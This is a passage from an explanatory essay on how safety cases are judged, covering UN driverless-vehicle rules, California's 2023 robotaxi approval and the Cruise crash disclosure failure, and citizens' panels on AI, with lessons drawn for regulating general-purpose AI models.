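A similar duty is coming in many other countries. In June 2026 the United Nations forum that sets vehicle standards adopted international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers must use a safety case and a safety management system (the company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards) to show that their driving systems pose no unreasonable risk. Officials expect to rely more on these and on monitoring cars already in use than on pass-or-fail tests, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects vehicle regulation documents.

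The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and accept one another's approvals. It was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, giving them six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation 26 has similar content but no legal force until a country writes it into its own law.

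The United States belongs only to the second treaty. The *Notice and Request for Comment* from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for public comment on the draft to inform the government's position. NHTSA has long invited companies to publish voluntary safety assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on. It is now updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases, but the comment period runs until July 2027.

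Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority examines the safety case, often with the help of a private testing company. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or further tests. A manufacturer can choose which country to apply to, and the others then accept the result. Industrial plants in Gujarat could similarly choose their auditors, with poor results. An authority has more to lose than a private auditor if it approves a dangerous car, but it may also want to attract the industry's business.

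Officials are still working out how to do the assessment. A workshop on applying the rules first met on 15 October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the association of testing companies and the car manufacturers' association share the workshop's secretariat. In a paper for a related group, British officials listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching instructions for assessors. Japan raised the concern that when a single AI model drives a car from camera to steering wheel, an investigator may not be able to reproduce a mistake or find its cause. Developers of general-purpose AI have the same difficulty with their safety cases.

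| Rule | Who examines the argument | Can they block a launch in advance? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The Commission's AI Office | No, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 | The public; the attorney general can seek penalties | No | In force since January 2026 |
| California's vehicle rules | The DMV, with outside experts if it wants them | Yes | Adopted in April 2026, partly phased in |
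| UN Regulation 185 | A national approval authority | Yes | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 |

### The vote on San Francisco's robotaxis

California's earlier robotaxi rules failed publicly. The state's DMV decides whether a driverless car may use the roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission decides whether its owner may charge passengers. In 2023, Cruise, controlled by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, asked the commission for permission to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Both already had DMV permits, and Cruise was selling driverless rides at night in part of the city.

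San Francisco's fire department objected. It had written up 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in its way, about one every four days. Cars had driven through emergency tape, stopped beside fires and blocked the driveways of fire stations. The city's transport agencies had counted almost 600 incidents of cars stopping unexpectedly or driving erratically since the spring of 2022, and suspected there were more, because the companies didn't have to report most of them. At a meeting with the commissioners on 7 August, the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said it wasn't her crews' job to babysit the cars. The city wanted the companies to expand in stages and report more data, but didn't ask for a ban.

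The companies relied on their crash records. Cruise had announced that its cars were in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over their first million driverless miles. Even if accurate, that figure didn't address the fire department's complaint about delayed fire engines.

On 10 August the commissioners heard more than six hours of public comment. Some blind and disabled residents wanted the service because human drivers had turned them away or treated them badly. Taxi drivers feared for their jobs, and other residents described near misses. The commission then approved both applications by three votes to one.

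The legal test explains much of the result. Under rules the commission had written in 2020, a company with a DMV permit had to submit a plan for keeping its passengers safe. If the plan met the requirements, objectors couldn't use the application to challenge the policy behind those requirements. A person waiting for a fire engine isn't a passenger, so the city's best evidence had little to do with the question before the commission, and the commission didn't have to weigh the 55 reports. It regarded safe driving as the DMV's responsibility, and the DMV had issued its permits without a hearing of this kind.

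Commissioner John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer, voted in favour. He acknowledged that the commission didn't yet have the data to compare the cars with human drivers, but said he believed in the technology's potential. Genevieve Shiroma voted against because she thought the commission didn't know enough about the cars' effect on emergency services. Both agreed that evidence was missing but disagreed about what should happen without it, a question that a burden of proof is supposed to settle in advance.

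The next night about ten Cruise cars stopped in the North Beach neighbourhood and blocked traffic. A week after the vote, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed.

### The October crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a collision with the side of the car, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

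Cruise's staff knew about the dragging when they met several agencies the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the staff had meant to play the full video instead of describing the dragging themselves. Poor internet connections interrupted some showings, and the staff didn't mention the dragging aloud. The DMV said it saw the video only up to the first stop and learned about the rest from another agency. The Public Utilities Commission received the full video more than two weeks after the crash. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that the staff had set out to deceive anyone.

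The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it concluded that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 it agreed to pay $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and paid $500,000. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business that December.

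### What better rules could have changed

Several rules for argument could have improved the August decision. A requirement to answer each substantial objection in writing would have made the commission either assess the risk to emergency services or send the question to the DMV. The companies would have had to explain how a fire crew could move one of their cars. A register of every unplanned stop, kept by the companies and open to the city, would have taken the place of the argument over how many incidents went unreported.

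The commission could also have taken a middle course, like the restricted release that suited the public best for an untested model in the running example. It could have let the companies expand by district or by hour, checked whether incidents rose with the number of cars, and made each step depend on the result. It might also have treated the two companies differently over time. Waymo kept operating, and its own researchers have since reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. A rule that held both companies back until they had proved their cars safe would have delayed Waymo's service too, with some loss to its would-be riders.

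California has adopted several of the changes the fire department needed. Under the 2026 rules, a driverless car company must answer a call from emergency crews within 30 seconds and order its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes of a message. It must also be able to immobilise a car or let an emergency official move it. These requirements came more than two and a half years after the vote, although the evidence for them was available at the hearing.

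Better argument would probably not have prevented the October crash. Nobody at the hearing had raised the possibility of a car pulling over with a person underneath it. Pulling over after a collision normally makes everyone safer, and the DMV's current rules still have it ask manufacturers how a failing car will move out of the traffic lanes where practicable. Engineers doing a thorough hazard analysis might have asked what happens if the car is wrong about the type of collision. A public meeting is a poor place to discover such a fault, because the people who attend know what the cars have done but not how the software makes decisions.

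Even if the commission had demanded a perfect safety case at the August hearing, Cruise could still have left the dragging out of its account of the October accident. Whether a company discloses such facts depends on whether it expects an omission to come to light, and on what it would lose if that happened. The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, which was small next to the more than $10 billion General Motors had put into Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. The DMV could impose that loss because it controlled access to the roads and because another agency had the video.

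Under the 2026 rules, the DMV can also suspend a permit, after 30 days' notice, if a company submits incorrect or misleading information in any report or reply to the department. It can still suspend a permit immediately if the company misrepresents safety information. SB 53 lets California fine an AI developer for a false statement, but the state can't withdraw a permit because the developer never needed one. In the EU, the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, which is comparable to suspending a permit.

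### What panels of citizens add

The commissioners learned from the six hours of comment which groups cared enough to attend, but not what San Franciscans in general would have wanted if they had heard both sides. Citizens' panels try to find that out by inviting a cross-section of the public, giving them evidence and time, and asking for recommendations.

In 2019 British researchers held two such juries on AI, in Coventry and Manchester, with the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research, among the partners. Each jury had 18 members and sat for five days. The jurors considered whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible even if nobody can explain its decisions, or less accurate but easier to explain. They heard expert witnesses on each side and discussed four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients,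 screening job applicants, and deciding which offenders could go on a rehabilitation programme. They mostly preferred accuracy in the two medical cases. For jobs and criminal justice they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. The regulator drew on the findings in its 2020 guidance, where it told organisations to fit their explanations to the setting.

Running two juries reduced the risk of an unrepresentative result. If 40% of the public hold a view, a jury of 18 people chosen at random will have a majority for it about 13% of the time. Two separate juries will both have one only about 2% of the time. A larger group is even more reliable, but it needs a way to let everyone speak.

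Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, introduced online forums called Alignment Assemblies in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, according to TIME's *Audrey Tang*. In March 2024 the government used one to decide how to respond to advertisements in which scammers used AI to impersonate well-known people. Civic AI, a site about Tang's work, cites this as an example of making public policy through such a forum. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose 447 people to reflect the population. They met by video in groups of about ten, with software transcribing and helping to run the discussions. By Tang's account, more than 85% supported the resulting measures, which included making platforms pay for losses from advertisements they hadn't checked. In July 2024 Taiwan's legislature passed a law that requires platforms to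 verify advertisers and can make them liable for victims' losses.

The law followed the assembly closely, but this doesn't prove that the assembly caused it. Scam advertisements were already unpopular, and a government planning a law may choose a subject on which it expects agreement. Tang also has a stake in the method's reputation. Most clearly, the assembly showed legislators that ordinary people, after hearing arguments about a rule the platforms opposed, would accept it.

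Neither panel had to judge whether a particular system was safe, and lay members would struggle to do so from a technical file. They are better placed to say how much harm the public would accept for a given benefit. In the running example, this is the value of *L*, which determines whether a model with a 5% chance of being dangerous should be deployed, and which tests cannot measure. The jurors' answers also suggest that *L* varies with the use. A developer that sets one standard of acceptable risk for all uses of its model ignores differences that matter to the people affected.

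A panel could be most useful to a regulator before any application arrives. It could help define "unreasonable risk" for driverless cars, or "acceptable" for an AI model, and officials could then hold each company's argument to that standard. Members would need to hear from both people who benefit from a system and people who bear its drawbacks, such as the blind passengers and the firefighters in San Francisco. The definitions would need revising as the uses changed, and a company might still dispute how the standard applied to its product.

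Such a standard is easier to set for a system with a limited job. Civic AI's material includes an argument that bounded, specialised systems are easier to govern than general-purpose agents. A manufacturer has to tell the DMV which roads, speeds and weather its car can handle, so a resident can ask whether the safety case covers the fog on her street. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and a company's published summary of its safety argument gives residents much less to check. The company could help them by naming the uses it has tested, the incidents that would prove its argument wrong, and the date when it will review the argument.
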